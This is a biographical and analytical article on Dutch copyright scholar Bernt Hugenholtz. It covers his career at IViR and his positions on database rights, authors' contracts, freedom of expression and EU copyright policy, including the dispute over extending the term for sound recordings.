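# Bernt Hugenholtz: his career and work in copyright law

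## Who is Bernt Hugenholtz, and what was his part in building IViR?

P. Bernt Hugenholtz (born 1955) is a Dutch scholar of copyright law. He is emeritus professor of intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, a former director of its Institute for Information Law (IViR, from its Dutch name), and a deputy judge at the Court of Appeal of The Hague. Since the 1990s he has also advised copyright lawmakers. IViR's profile, *Prof. P.B. Hugenholtz*, states that his consulting clients include the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, a UN agency), the OECD, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Dutch government. It also lists him as a founder of two groups of European scholars, the Wittem Group and the European Copyright Society.

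Lawmakers call on him partly because he started early. He was studying the copyright problems of computer networks around 1980, and he finished a doctorate on the protection of databases in 1989, seven years before the EU legislated on the subject. When the Commission wanted a report on intellectual property and the "information superhighway" in 1994, few European lawyers had studied the question for as long. He also knows the law from working as a ministry official, an advocate and a judge. When he joined the Amsterdam law firm Brinkhof, his new colleague Remy Chavannes praised his ability to turn academic insights into practice (Brinkhof, 2022). His career supports that description, though firms routinely praise new recruits in this way.

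Hugenholtz advises on copyright law, but he also takes sides. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2021 book in his honour, Senftleben, Poort and colleagues write that he has campaigned against longer terms of protection and for users' freedoms and fair pay for authors.

Information law, a term that recurs throughout Hugenholtz's work, is the study of the legal rules on making, owning, sharing and restricting information. It includes copyright, media law, telecommunications law and privacy. Egbert Dommering, IViR's first director, set out the idea in a history of the institute, *Nieuwe visies op intellectuele vrijheid, producten van de geest, en privacy* (2007). In his account, the field covers information from production through distribution to storage and use. At every stage, the lawyer asks who owns the information, who may use it freely, whose privacy is at stake and what the government's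 role should be.

Copyright is an author's exclusive right to control copying and public use of an original work. It covers the work's form but not the facts in it, so Dommering describes it as protecting the skin of information. A neighbouring right is a similar right for performers, producers, broadcasters or publishers rather than authors. A singer who records someone else's song has a neighbouring right in the performance, while the songwriter has the copyright in the song. The database right, which the EU created in 1996, protects substantial investment in a database even if nothing in it is original. A company that spends heavily on collecting addresses can therefore stop a rival from taking them in bulk. An exception, also called a limitation, permits a use without the owner's consent, as when a reviewer quotes a novel.

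### From Groningen to a chair in Amsterdam

Hugenholtz wanted to be a journalist. In *IP Professor Bernt Hugenholtz Reflects on Authorship in the Digital Era* (2019), an interview with Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of his book series, he recalled that the editor of Groningen's newspaper told pupils at a school careers day to do something useful and study law instead. He began studying law at the University of Groningen in 1973 and received his degree on 19 November 1980.

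His thesis supervisor there had just subscribed to a new legal database, accessed over the telephone line, and thought it must have some legal implications. Hugenholtz wrote about them without having seen a real computer. When he had nearly finished, he got permission to visit the university's mainframe, which still ran on punch cards, and asked the operator to search for "copyright and information retrieval", the title of the thesis. The search found nothing, and he used the empty result as his cover page. The thesis won a Kluwer prize for the best Dutch master's thesis in law of 1981.

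Hugenholtz was a legal adviser in the radio, television and press department of the Ministry of Culture from 1981 to 1983, where he represented the Netherlands at international meetings on intellectual property. He then spent a year as a visiting scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles. These dates come from a curriculum vitae he attached to a 2012 declaration in *The Authors Guild, Inc. et al v. Hathitrust et al*, an American lawsuit over scanned library books. HathiTrust, the digital library being sued, filed the declaration in its defence.

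In 1984 he moved to the University of Amsterdam as a doctoral researcher, a job he says he owed to the prize-winning thesis. The CV lists his whole time there under "Professor", although he didn't start as one. In 1987 he published a book on software copyright with the law scholar Jaap Spoor. He received his doctorate with distinction on 24 November 1989, according to the university's register of professors (*prof. mr. P.B. Hugenholtz*). His supervisors were Feer Verkade of Leiden and Dommering of Amsterdam. The dissertation, *Auteursrecht op informatie* ("Copyright in information"), compared how the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany protected factual data and collections of data.

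From 1990 to 1998 he worked both at the university and as an advocate at Stibbe, an Amsterdam law firm. According to WIPO's list of arbitrators and mediators (2020), his experience includes more than eight years of litigation in Dutch trial and appeal courts, mostly over copyrights and trademarks, and several arbitrations. The CV lists his position at Stibbe as advocate, while Brinkhof's announcement gives it as "lawyer/partner".

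Hugenholtz became a full professor of information law on 1 August 1998 and left practice the same year. His inaugural lecture, "Sleeping with the enemy", was about authors and the companies that exploit their work. He gave it on 24 November 1999, ten years to the day after his doctorate.

Hugenholtz returned to court as a judge, serving as a deputy judge at the Court of Appeal in Arnhem from 2003, according to WIPO. There he was the referring judge in an unusual case about whether copyright can protect the taste of a cheese, meaning that he put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives binding interpretations of EU law. The Court of Justice answered no, because nobody can describe a taste precisely enough to apply copyright to it objectively. At some point he added a post in The Hague. Brinkhof's undated profile, *Bernt Hugenholtz*, lists him at both courts,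 while IViR's current profile mentions only The Hague.

Hugenholtz also worked at the University of Bergen in Norway. He held a visiting chair there in 2007 and was a part-time professor ("Professor II") in its law faculty from 2008 until 2024.

### How IViR began

In 2021 IViR held a conference in honour of Hugenholtz. The event's web page, *International Conference in Honour of Bernt Hugenholtz* (IViR, 2021), calls him "a founding father" of both information law and IViR, but the evidence that he helped found the institute is weak. Announcing its 25th anniversary in *IViR Anniversary Conference (Information Influx), 2-4 July 2014*, Hugenholtz (2013) wrote, at least half jokingly, that its founding "is shrouded in myth and mystery".

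According to Dommering's history, four departments of the Amsterdam law faculty, including constitutional law and intellectual property, joined in a research programme on information law and freedom of expression in 1984. Outside the faculty, the city of Amsterdam, local businesses, the state telephone company PTT, Philips and the city's cable television company were holding their own talks and saw a need for an institute on information and communication. Partly as a result, a foundation to promote information law was founded in 1986. That same year, the faculty decided to set up the institute, and the education minister named it a centre of excellence and provided start-up money. IBM's Dutch branch supplied eight personal computers. Work began in late 1987, and the University Council took the formal decision on 20 June 1989.

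The institute's own description differs on two points. IViR says it has been operational since 1986 and that the university's Executive Board established it in 1989. Dommering's version is more detailed and draws on the institute's 1988 annual report, so his date of late 1987 is probably the better one for the start of actual research. The year 1986 matches the date of the faculty's decision. All accounts give 1989 for the official establishment.

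Dommering names no founder and calls the institute a joint initiative of government, business and university. He had some reason to claim more credit for himself, since he took a part-time chair in information law in 1988, became the first director in 1989 and started the main lines of research. Hugenholtz was there early, and his dissertation is first on Dommering's list of doctorates from the research programme. But he was still a doctoral researcher when the faculty and the minister made their decisions, so it is hard to see how he could have founded the institute in the ordinary sense.

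His own CV also lists him only as director of IViR, though it names him as founder of the Dutch Association for Media and Communications Law, which according to Dommering came into being at the same time as the institute. The current IViR profile likewise calls him "founder" of the two European groups and "former Director" of IViR. Only the conference page, which is a tribute, calls him a "founding father" of IViR. That description is fair if it means one of the people who shaped the institute in its first years.

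Dommering writes that Hugenholtz led the institute's research on digital copyright from the outset. This work led to a colloquium in July 1995, held with the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, on the future of copyright in a digital environment. One speaker, the American internet activist John Perry Barlow, asked who in the audience ever used the internet, and Dommering remembered a few hesitant fingers going up. Senftleben and colleagues credit the colloquium with helping to establish information law as a discipline. From 1995 to 1999 Hugenholtz also led the legal side of IMPRIMATUR, an EU-funded project on digital rights management, the technical systems that control what a buyer can do with a digital work.

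### Director and editor

Hugenholtz probably served as a director of IViR for some twenty-two years, from 1992 to 2014, apparently without a break. His CV lists him as director from 1992, while IViR's profile *Prof. E.J. Dommering* lists Dommering as director from 1989 to 2004, so the two most likely shared the post. Hugenholtz then seems to have shared it with Nico van Eijk, a telecommunications lawyer who had joined as a doctoral candidate in 1987. According to IViR's notice of van Eijk's departure, he became co-director in 2004 and director in 2014. Dommering's 2007 history calls Hugenholtz the current director, but the end date of 2014 is an inference because the notice does not name van Eijk's fellow director.

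Senftleben and colleagues write that IViR grew into a world-famous institute under Hugenholtz's leadership. All five worked with him there, and Martin Senftleben, Mireille van Eechoud and Natali Helberger took their doctorates in its research programme. Dommering gives figures for the period up to 2007. The permanent staff stayed at five or six full-time posts, while grants and commissioned research paid for everyone else and brought the average to about twenty people. The programme produced thirty doctorates between 1989 and 2007, and a specialised master's degree started in 2005. According to IViR's *About Us*, the institute had more than 25 researchers some time after its 2014 anniversary.

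The institute grew on outside money, much of it from bodies that Hugenholtz advised, so his advisory work and his building of the institute overlapped to some extent. IViR lists the Dutch government, the European Parliament and Commission, the OECD and WIPO among those that usually commission its research. It also says that its projects must meet national standards of scientific independence and that it does no consultancy.

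Private donors also helped. In 2019 Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor who had long taught on IViR's summer copyright course, and the entrepreneur Bob Glushko paid for a student laboratory. Hugenholtz called it the first of its kind in Europe (Information Law and Policy Lab, 2019).

Hugenholtz had a reputation for being strict but fair with the researchers he taught. Senftleben and colleagues write that he gave doctoral candidates room for their own ideas and then tested those ideas rigorously. Many of these candidates went on to senior posts in universities and legal practice.

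His other long-running job was editing the Information Law Series, the institute's academic books with Kluwer. The series grew out of a 1991 congress in Amsterdam where IViR presented its research programme to an international audience. Hugenholtz and Dommering edited the first volume, on copyright in works of fact, and at first they ran the series together. IViR lists Hugenholtz as sole general editor from 2000 until 2023 and Senftleben as his successor from 2024. The general editor chose the manuscripts and oversaw their publication. By early 2025 the series had 48 volumes, several of them dissertations written at the institute.

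In September 2024 IViR and Kluwer began putting earlier volumes of the Information Law Series online free of charge. Hugenholtz (2025), in *More Great Copyright Books Freely Available on Information Law Series Archive*, announced ten more, including the dissertations of Senftleben and van Eechoud. Wolters Kluwer (2011) had earlier launched the Kluwer Copyright Blog, on European copyright law, with Hugenholtz and his IViR colleague Lucie Guibault as managing editors.

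### Since retirement

Hugenholtz was already emeritus when Brinkhof announced his arrival on 23 May 2022. The conference in his honour was on 24 September 2021, so he probably retired around then. Speakers from Europe, Israel and the United States discussed intellectual property and sport, a theme he had suggested, and the institute presented him with *Intellectual Property and Sports* (2021), a 455-page volume of essays in his own series. The programme has no farewell lecture. In 2022 the German law professor Thomas Hoeren, who had written for the volume, interviewed him about his academic career; the recording is on YouTube.

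Hugenholtz still works part-time at Brinkhof as "of counsel", a senior adviser who trains young lawyers and advises clients. Dommering practised there until 2018, and the two had also overlapped at Stibbe in the 1990s. Hugenholtz still sits in intellectual property cases in The Hague, and he teaches in Munich, Milan, Prague, Amsterdam and Bergen. According to his University of Amsterdam staff page, *Prof. mr. P.B. (Bernt) Hugenholtz*, he also comments on copyright judgments for *Nederlandse Jurisprudentie*, a leading Dutch law report, and chairs the standing committee on plagiarism of Buma-Stemra, the society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters.

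## What did he argue about copyright before he turned to AI?

Hugenholtz began by asking whether anyone should own facts. In the late 1990s he turned to authors' contracts, and then to the freedom to use other people's works. Throughout, he held to the view from his dissertation that the limits of copyright are policy choices and that lawmakers should make them openly.

### Copyright in facts

Judges in the Netherlands, West Germany and the United States protected catalogues, telephone books, radio schedules, price lists and even rosters of church sermons, despite the old maxim that copyright protects form and not facts. In *Auteursrecht op informatie*, Hugenholtz (1989) tried to reconcile the maxim with the case law and concluded that the maxim was flawed.

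His argument starts from information theory. Information is any message that reduces the receiver's uncertainty, and it has three levels: the arrangement of signs, their meaning, and their effect on or value to the receiver. Hugenholtz found that copyright lawyers move between these levels without much consistency. They compare signs in cases of outright piracy, compare meanings in plagiarism cases, and judge value when they ask whether a work is original. He concluded that the object of copyright is information that people have produced. Nothing in the nature of that information separates protected form from free content, since the same novel can be described as a string of words, a plot or a general idea. When a court labels something a "fact", it has decided, usually without admitting it, that the thing should stay free.

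He was just as sceptical of the free-choice test, under which a work is original if its maker had enough real alternatives, because somebody still has to decide which choices are too obvious to count, and the answer differs between art and science. He also expected the requirement of a human maker to weaken. Once machines gained some "creative" autonomy, he wrote, it would be enough to point to a person responsible for organising the work.

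The United States, Germany and the Netherlands all protected trivial material. American courts rewarded "sweat of the brow", the labour of collecting. German courts protected what they called *kleine Münze* (small change) and required little more than some distinctiveness. Dutch law went furthest, because its *geschriftenbescherming* (protection of writings) covered any text intended for publication, original or not. But this protection was thin, and a competitor could avoid it by putting the data in a different order.

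Computers made that weakness serious. Copyright in a collection normally rests on an original selection or arrangement. Hugenholtz saw that users with database software would soon do their own sorting and want only the raw data, which was the most valuable part of the collection and the part copyright protected least.

Hugenholtz gave qualified support to legal protection for collections of facts. He had no objection in principle to protecting single facts, since he thought scientists create theories rather than merely find them. But he saw a practical problem, because a bare fact carries no trace of its maker and authorship is therefore hard to prove. He thought news agencies needed a short head start on their competitors, not a monopoly lasting fifty years after the reporter's death, and that German unfair competition law, which stopped only systematic piracy, suited them better. In general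 he wanted to keep copyright broad and balance it with exceptions, perhaps including a rule like American fair use, under which courts decide case by case whether an unlicensed use is fair. He thought the Dutch should keep their protection of writings until lawmakers had made these changes.

The US Supreme Court gave a good reply two years later in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory. It rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine and held that nobody can have copyright in facts, however hard they worked to collect them. The ruling shows that a conventional boundary can still be workable. I think Hugenholtz's diagnosis still holds, but his remedy looks worse, because under a broad right with flexible exceptions the user has to justify copying a fact.

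In the preface to the 2005 reissue, Hugenholtz admitted that he had paid too little attention to the danger of proliferating rights, but he stood by his view that protection for data is a policy choice. In *Goodbye, Geschriftenbescherming!*, Hugenholtz (2013) called the Dutch rule a legal anomaly left over from an eighteenth-century printer's right.

### The database right

The EU chose a different solution in 1996. Grosheide explains in *Database Protection* that copying a database's structure infringes its copyright, while copying its contents infringes the new database right. Hugenholtz disliked this right, even though it covers the raw data he had called the valuable part. In the 2005 preface he wondered whether copyright in the collector's "sweat" would have been better. National courts were applying the database right to websites, telephone books and newspaper job advertisements, and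 the database directive allowed only a handful of exceptions, compared with 21 in the 2001 copyright directive. At a Max Planck Institute conference in November 2004, Hugenholtz complained that very few of the database right's exceptions reflected free speech, even though no other intellectual property right comes so close to information itself.

Lawmakers had argued that the right would stimulate database production. In "Europe's Database Experiment", published in *Science* in 2001, Stephen Maurer, Hugenholtz and Harlan Onsrud asked whether it had done so. Much of the evidence appears to come from a study Maurer did for the Canadian government. Onsrud (2001) reports in *Database Protection and Academic Research* that Maurer compared 1,164 database providers in Canada, the United States, Britain, Germany and France between 1993 and 2001, and interviewed scholars, officials, lawyers and executives.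 The number of firms entering the European market jumped once, when countries introduced the right, and then fell back to about its earlier level.

A count of firms is a rough measure, since it misses the size and quality of their databases, and the internet boom fell in the same years. But the European Commission later reached a similar result. Its first evaluation, in 2005, found 3,095 European entries in a leading database directory for 2004, against 3,092 in 1998, and called the right's economic impact unproven. A second evaluation in 2018 again found no proven effect on production. The right stayed in force after publishers told the Commission it was crucial to their business. They are right that such counts cannot show what would have happened without it, but supporters of a new monopoly had the burden of showing a benefit, and the Commission found no proof of one.

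Hugenholtz also wrote about the "spin-off" theory, which narrows the database right by interpreting it to exclude databases that are mere by-products of another activity. Football fixture lists are the standard example. A league has to decide who plays whom and when, even if nobody wants to buy the list, so it needs no extra reward for making one. It is also the only possible source of the data, which makes a monopoly more harmful. In November 2004 the Court of Justice reached nearly the same result in cases about fixture lists and horse racing. It held that only money spent on finding, checking or presenting existing data counts toward protection, not money spent on creating the data.

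Creating data is hard to distinguish from collecting them. A company that pays people to record goals during a match might be doing either, and in 2013 the English Court of Appeal decided that one such company was collecting data and had the database right. Sensors in cars and factories raise the same problem on a larger scale.

In 2017 the European Commission suggested a new "data producer's right" for machine-generated data. In "Data Property: Unwelcome Guest in the House of IP", Hugenholtz objected that it would undermine the existing intellectual property system and restrict competition, research and free expression. Supporters argued that firms would trade data more readily if they clearly owned it. This argument is weak where firms can already control access through contracts and technology. The EU did not create the right. Its Data Act of 2023 gives users access to data from their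 connected products and excludes such data from the database right.

### Authors and their publishers

In his inaugural lecture, *Sleeping with the Enemy*, Hugenholtz (1999) discussed who benefits from copyright. He began with the Dutch copyright association, whose more than 500 members included 240 advocates and five independent authors. While the authors slept, he said, publishers and producers kept extending the rights that the law grants in the authors' name.

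Hugenholtz described the history of copyright as one in which publishers lost a monopoly and then regained it. Early modern rulers gave printing privileges to publishers. When legislators later gave copyright to authors instead, publishers obtained it by contract and benefited from the change, because a right tied to the author's life lasted far longer than the old privileges. Authors improved their position through protective laws, unions and collecting societies. By the 1990s it was weakening again because productions involved ever larger teams, media companies were merging into multinationals, and digital technology was erasing the borders between media. Publishers who no longer knew where a work might earn money asked for all rights in every medium.

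Music publishing was an example of where this could lead. Many publishers hardly printed sheet music any more and mostly collected fees on a catalogue of rights. Hugenholtz also found it ironic that authors had to sign everything away just when the internet let them reach the public on their own. He thought the two were connected, since authors had become potential competitors to publishers. The English version, *The Great Copyright Robbery*, reduced authors' choice to "sign away their rights or starve".

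He proposed a few general rules instead of a separate statutory contract for each industry, because practice changes quickly and companies widely ignore such detailed rules. Rights would return to the author if the publisher left them unused for, say, three years, and the author of an unexpected bestseller would get extra pay. He suggested that the law should perhaps also forbid the transfer of rights for uses not yet known. Model contracts and collective agreements could cover much of the rest.

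Hugenholtz himself raised the objection that copyright has always served publishers in practice, so there is no point in pretending otherwise. He answered that a right for investors would not depend on creativity or last for the author's lifetime and beyond, but would have a short fixed term, like the database right. Film producers have a better case, since a single set designer should not be able to block a film with a thousand contributors. He accepted that producers may need to hold the rights, but saw no reason for them to keep all the later income.

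A harder objection comes from the lecture itself. Hugenholtz thought general contract law inadequate partly because cheated authors rarely go to court. A bestseller clause has the same weakness, because a freelancer who depends on a few companies will hesitate to sue one of them. Publishers can add that their successes pay for their failures, so they may offer smaller advances if they have to share the profits from the successes. The Netherlands nevertheless put rules on bestsellers and unused rights into its Copyright Act in 2015. Hugenholtz had ended the lecture by telling the authors in the room to wake up, stand up and create, but sign nothing.

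### Free expression

In the lecture, he criticised Dutch law for failing to account for authors' own use of copyright works. The law let critics quote a poem in a review, but it did not let writers quote a few lines simply because they admired them. It had no exception for parody. A congregation could sing hymns during a service, but anyone who kept singing them after leaving the church infringed copyright.

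In the 2001 chapter *Copyright and Freedom of Expression in Europe*, Hugenholtz considered whether judges could fill such gaps by invoking the human right to free expression. He reviewed case law, mainly from Germany, the Netherlands and France, and saw signs that the European Convention on Human Rights might limit overbroad protection. At the 2004 conference he disputed the usual defence that copyright leaves ideas free for anyone to report in other words, arguing that sometimes the form is itself the fact. A description cannot replace the amateur film of President Kennedy's assassination, or the letter that Theo van Gogh's killer had left on the Dutch filmmaker's body that week.

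His favourite example was a Dutch case in which Scientology sued the journalist Karin Spaink for putting its unpublished documents online as part of her critical reporting. In 2003 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found that no copyright exception applied, but it rejected the claim because free expression outweighed Scientology's interests. Hugenholtz thought such rulings should remain rare, and counted them on "one or two hands". He thought judges should normally read the existing exceptions generously. Some critics found free expression too vague to decide cases. He answered that human rights case law gives it content, above all in its protection of the press and public debate. He conceded that lawmakers might become lazy if they expected judges to correct their work.

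European courts have accepted only part of this. Voorhoof and Høedt-Rasmussen (2013), in *ECHR*, reported that the European Court of Human Rights had confirmed in *Ashby Donald* that copyright enforcement can interfere with free expression, although it found no violation. In 2019 the Court of Justice told national judges to interpret copyright exceptions in light of fundamental rights, but not to go beyond those EU law allows. It reasoned that if every national court could set copyright aside in the name of free speech, the law would differ from country to country and nobody could rely on it, which is also the best reply to Hugenholtz. A Dutch court probably could not decide the Scientology case the same way today.

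Hugenholtz (2026) returned to the conflict between copyright and freedom of expression in *Copyright, Freedom of Expression and the World Cup*, his speech opening the congress of ALAI, the international authors' rights association, in The Hague on 18 June 2026. His position has changed little. He said that copyright's own limits are often enough to resolve the conflict, "but not always", and that states have a duty to provide robust exceptions for quotation, news reporting and parody. He acknowledged that no copyright rule has yet failed the human rights court's test. He also disagreed with a French ruling that a football magazine had infringed FIFA's copyright by showing the World Cup trophy on its cover.

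He gave more attention than before to freedom of the arts. He argued that artistic reuse deserves protection for its own sake, because free speech law favours news, politics and other speech of general interest, while art needs no purpose. The Court of Justice had just moved in that direction. In April 2026, in a long dispute over a one-second sample of the German band Kraftwerk, it held that the exception for pastiche covers works in a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with earlier ones. Hugenholtz asked whether this amounts to a right to remix but did not answer. He did not oppose payment, and said that free expression gives nobody a right to "free ride" on authors' work. He ended by warning that a flood of cheap AI-generated content endangers both copyright and free expression.

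### How much flexibility does EU law allow?

Copyright law blocks many uses that have little to do with major public debates. The notes in *Bernt Hugenholtz on Flexing Authors' Rights* (2013) record his examples: short clips in documentaries, remixes on social media, search engines, data mining and the song-recognition app Shazam. The 2001 copyright directive allowed only a closed list of exceptions, and national laws often adopted narrow versions of them.

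In *Fair use in Europe* (2011), Hugenholtz and Martin Senftleben examined what countries could do without waiting for the EU to act. The paper was timely because, as Communia noted, Britain's Hargreaves Review had just concluded that importing American fair use would meet "significant difficulties". Hugenholtz and Senftleben proposed that a country could copy the directive's whole list of exceptions into its own law and combine it with the three-step test. This test, from international treaties, allows exceptions only in certain special cases, where they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. The result would be a semi-open norm "almost as flexible" as fair use. Countries could also permit some creative reuse through the right of adaptation, which the EU had not harmonised.

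Open norms make outcomes harder to predict, but according to IE-Forum's slides *Toward flexible copyright* (2012), continental private law already relies on open terms such as reasonableness and fairness. In *Copyright in the EU*, Rosati argues that once the EU has regulated a matter, member states lose much of their freedom to legislate on it, and a country that chooses an exception from the list must normally adopt its full wording. Her rule makes it harder for countries to tailor exceptions to local needs, but it does not rule out the boldest proposal, because a country could still copy the whole list.

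The three-step test has turned out to be a bigger obstacle. *From Flexible Balancing Tool to Quasi-Constitutional Straitjacket* (Senftleben, 2020) argues that the EU has used the test mainly to restrict exceptions, although it can also support them. In *Flexible Copyright*, Hugenholtz still maintained that EU law does not prevent flexible national norms. In practice, much of the movement towards flexibility has come from the Court of Justice. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Recreating Europe's report datasets and data analysis on EU and comparative copyright* (2023), the Court has broadened some exceptions to keep them effective and has developed a general doctrine of "fair balance" between competing rights. Europe has gained some flexibility, but less of it through national legislation than Hugenholtz and Senftleben had proposed.

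### Two reference books

Hugenholtz has also co-written and edited reference books for lawyers on current copyright law. *International Copyright*, written with Paul Goldstein of Stanford, covers the treaties, the choice of which country's law applies, and how national laws differ on ownership, rights and exceptions. *Concise European Copyright Law*, edited with the German scholar Thomas Dreier, goes through the EU directives and the main treaties article by article, with short comments by specialists.

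## How has he tried to shape European copyright law?

Hugenholtz has tried to influence European copyright law by writing studies for the bodies that make it, drafting a model law with other professors, and helping to found a society that sends its opinions to courts and legislators. He has seldom got the law he wanted, and the EU rejected his advice most openly in a dispute over old sound recordings.

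### Studies for lawmakers

The CV attached to his HathiTrust declaration says who commissioned most of his studies. He and Kamiel Koelman wrote one for WIPO in 1999 on the liability of internet providers for copyright infringement. In 2004 he and Lucie Guibault examined for the Dutch Ministry of Justice whether authors' contracts needed statutory rules. The Netherlands introduced some eleven years later. He also sat on the committee that advises the Dutch justice minister on copyright. Some of his studies had private clients, including the Business Software Alliance, a trade association with a stake in the subject. In 2003 it commissioned a study on the future of levies, the charges on blank media and copying equipment that compensate rightholders for private copying.

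In 2002 he and Reinier Bakels reported to the European Parliament on whether computer programs should be patentable. The Commission had just proposed a directive on patents for "computer-implemented inventions", which many programmers feared would lead to patents on software itself. Parliament rejected the directive in July 2005, after three years of heavy lobbying, so the vote is weak evidence of the report's influence.

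Hugenholtz wrote his best-known attack on an EU law on his own initiative. *Why the Copyright Directive is Unimportant, and Possibly Invalid* (Hugenholtz, 2000) criticised the directive that the EU was about to adopt for the internet age. The directive was meant to bring European law into line with the 1996 WIPO treaties and to harmonise copyright more widely. He thought the EU could have done the first in months by copying out the treaties, and that combining the two under pressure from the copyright industries and the United States had produced a text full of compromises. The Commission had wanted a short list of exceptions, but member states defended their own until the list reached twenty. Nearly all were optional, so a country could leave its law much as it was. He admitted that, after several readings, he still did not understand most of the provision meant to reconcile technical locks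 with users' rights.

Hugenholtz called the copyright directive "possibly invalid" because it had the same legal basis as a ban on tobacco advertising, which the Court of Justice annulled in October 2000 because it did not help the internal market. He offered to represent any member state that wanted to challenge the directive, free of charge. None did, and the directive is still in force. He also called it "unimportant", which was a poor prediction, since the Court has built much of European copyright law on its broad terms. But he correctly predicted that the Court would have to finish the legislature's job.

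The Commission later paid him to look at the subject again, ordering two studies from IViR in December 2005, including one on how member states had applied the 2001 directive. The team delivered that study in 2007, and van Eechoud, Hugenholtz and colleagues (2009) updated its findings in *Harmonizing European Copyright Law*. They reported no real harmonisation of the rules on technical locks. Some countries let only the individual user complain about a lock, while others also let interest groups do so, and some had set up mediators or administrative bodies. The directive did not require rightholders to accommodate parody, criticism or news reporting. They recommended a ban on breaking locks only where this leads to infringement, and a duty to accommodate exceptions that rest on fundamental rights.

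The EU has not rewritten those rules, but in 2019 it introduced several compulsory exceptions, including ones for digital teaching and for preserving works in libraries, and barred contracts from overriding them. This partly addresses the complaint about optional exceptions.

IViR's other study for the Commission was *The Recasting of Copyright & Related Rights for the Knowledge Economy* (2006). The Commission wanted to know whether its seven copyright directives were consistent with each other and whether it should legislate on several new points. Hugenholtz, Mireille van Eechoud and colleagues advised restraint until the EU had a coherent view of what copyright is for. According to the Open Rights Group's summary, they thought harmonisation could achieve little while anyone selling music or films across Europe still had to clear the rights country by country.

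Hugenholtz and his colleagues advised against a special rule for the copyright term of songs by two or more writers, which they considered a small problem that mostly affected opera, but the EU adopted one in 2011. For orphan works, whose owners nobody can find, they preferred licences from a public authority. In the 2009 book they considered EU legislation premature, though they suggested that countries might recognise one another's schemes. The EU passed a directive in 2012 that included mutual recognition but relied on an exception for libraries, museums and similar institutions rather than licences. The main dispute was over their advice on sound recordings.

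### The dispute over sound recordings

Performers and record producers have neighbouring rights in their recordings. At the time, these rights lasted fifty years in the EU. Rights in the early records of Cliff Richard and the Beatles were about to expire, and the record industry wanted the term extended to ninety-five years, as in the United States. In 2006, a British government review had advised against any extension.

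The IViR team began with the purpose of the producer's right, which is to let a company recover its investment. They found that most recordings earn back their cost within months or a few years, or never do. Recording had also become cheaper, and the main international treaty required only twenty years of protection. They even saw a case for a shorter term. They thought performers had a stronger claim, because performing is creative work and many performers outlive a fifty-year term. But most performers sign their rights over to record companies, and the few whose records still sell after fifty years are the least likely to be poor. Better contracts, pensions and lifelong protection against the mutilation of their recordings would, they argued, help performers more than a longer term. In *Never Forever* (2008), Natali Helberger, Nicole Dufft, Stef van Gompel and Hugenholtz repeated the case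 against extension and called the argument that it would help performers "probably a fallacy".

On 16 July 2008 the Commission proposed a ninety-five-year term anyway. Angelopoulos (2008) explained in *Proposal for an Extension of the Term of Protection in Phonograms* that the longer term would cover every recording still protected when the law took effect. For performers, the Commission also proposed that producers put 20% of their revenue from the extra years into a fund for session musicians, and that performers be able to reclaim recordings a company no longer sold. The Commission wrote in its explanation that there had been "no need for external expertise", and its impact assessment mentioned the IViR study once, in a footnote.

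Hugenholtz protested the Commission's silence about IViR's advice in an *Open Letter concerning European Commission's 'Intellectual Property Package'* (2008) to its president, José Manuel Barroso. He pointed out that the Commission's call for tenders had asked for an examination of the term of protection. Its officials had discussed the work with IViR at every stage, approved it and published it. He accepted that the Commission was free to reject the advice, but he expected it to answer the arguments. He wrote that its silence seemed to show "an intention to mislead" the other EU institutions and the public. The legal news service OUT-LAW reported in *European Commission is misleading EU on copyright extension, says academic* that the Commission had also paid for the studies.

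He was right that the Commission had left out expertise it had asked for. The charge of intent is harder to prove, since officials may have meant only that they needed no more studies. Bill Newton Dunn (2008), a member of the European Parliament, also complained, arguing in *Extending copyright*, a written question to the Commission, that its plan contradicted the IViR study, a Cambridge study and a statement by forty European academics.

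That October the Commission's staff did reply to the academics, in a *Commission services non-paper on a Joint Academic Statement* (2008). They cited the IViR study repeatedly, often for their own side. Their main points were these:

- Performers keep their right to payment for broadcasts and public playing even after signing away other rights, so they would all gain from a longer term.
- With the session musicians' fund, an average performer's payments would rise from between €46 and €737 a year to between €130 and €2,065.
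- Record companies use income from old hits to pay for new artists. The extension would bring them €44 million to €843 million, of which they would reinvest about 17%.
- Prices would not rise, because shops such as iTunes charged the same for protected and unprotected recordings.

The staff conceded that broadcasters would not pay more in total, so the same money would have to be "sliced more thinly" and older performers would gain partly at the expense of other performers. The investment argument is also weak, because the Commission's own figures show that about 83% of the extra revenue would go to something other than new artists. The staff fairly objected that IViR had no empirical evidence of a price increase. Their best argument was the moral one that performers should have an income from their work for life. But that argument supports extending only the performers' term, which the IViR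 team had itself called the more sensible course. The Commission had even considered protecting performers for life or fifty years, whichever was longer, before it chose ninety-five years for both performers and producers.

Parliament cut the proposed term to seventy years in 2009, and a group of mainly northern and eastern European governments then blocked the proposal in the Council. When Denmark changed sides in April 2011, Hugenholtz wrote a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, *O No, Not Again*. He noted that the works of Paul Klee and F. Scott Fitzgerald had entered the public domain that January while still worth a great deal of money, yet nobody had lobbied to extend their copyright. The EU adopted the seventy-year term in September, along with the fund and the right to reclaim unsold recordings. OUT-LAW, in *Consumers will lose out following extension of performers' copyrights, academic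 claims* (2011), quoted one academic's estimate that the extension would cost the public more than €1 billion. Opponents had shortened the extension and delayed it by two years, but Hugenholtz had failed to prevent it.

### A model law from the Wittem Group

In the last chapters of the 2009 book, Hugenholtz moved from individual directives to how the EU makes them. A directive can take more than ten years to go from proposal to national law. Directives tend to raise protection because countries with strong rights resist weakening them, and national judges still interpret the common rules according to their own legal traditions. He wanted academics to act as "quality controllers" in Brussels, and he favoured replacing national copyright laws with a single European one.

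By then, Hugenholtz was already helping to write a model for European copyright law. In *The Wittem Group's European Copyright Code*, he traces the group to a project on intellectual property that he ran with Antoon Quaedvlieg of Nijmegen and Dirk Visser of Leiden. A research programme funded by the Dutch government sponsored the project. At a 2003 meeting at Château Wittem, near Maastricht, the three decided to write a code and to invite colleagues from across Europe. The drafting committee had seven professors, including Lionel Bently of Cambridge, so that both the British and continental traditions were represented. One or two members drafted each chapter and then defended it before an advisory board and invited experts. The group kept industry and other interested parties out of its meetings.

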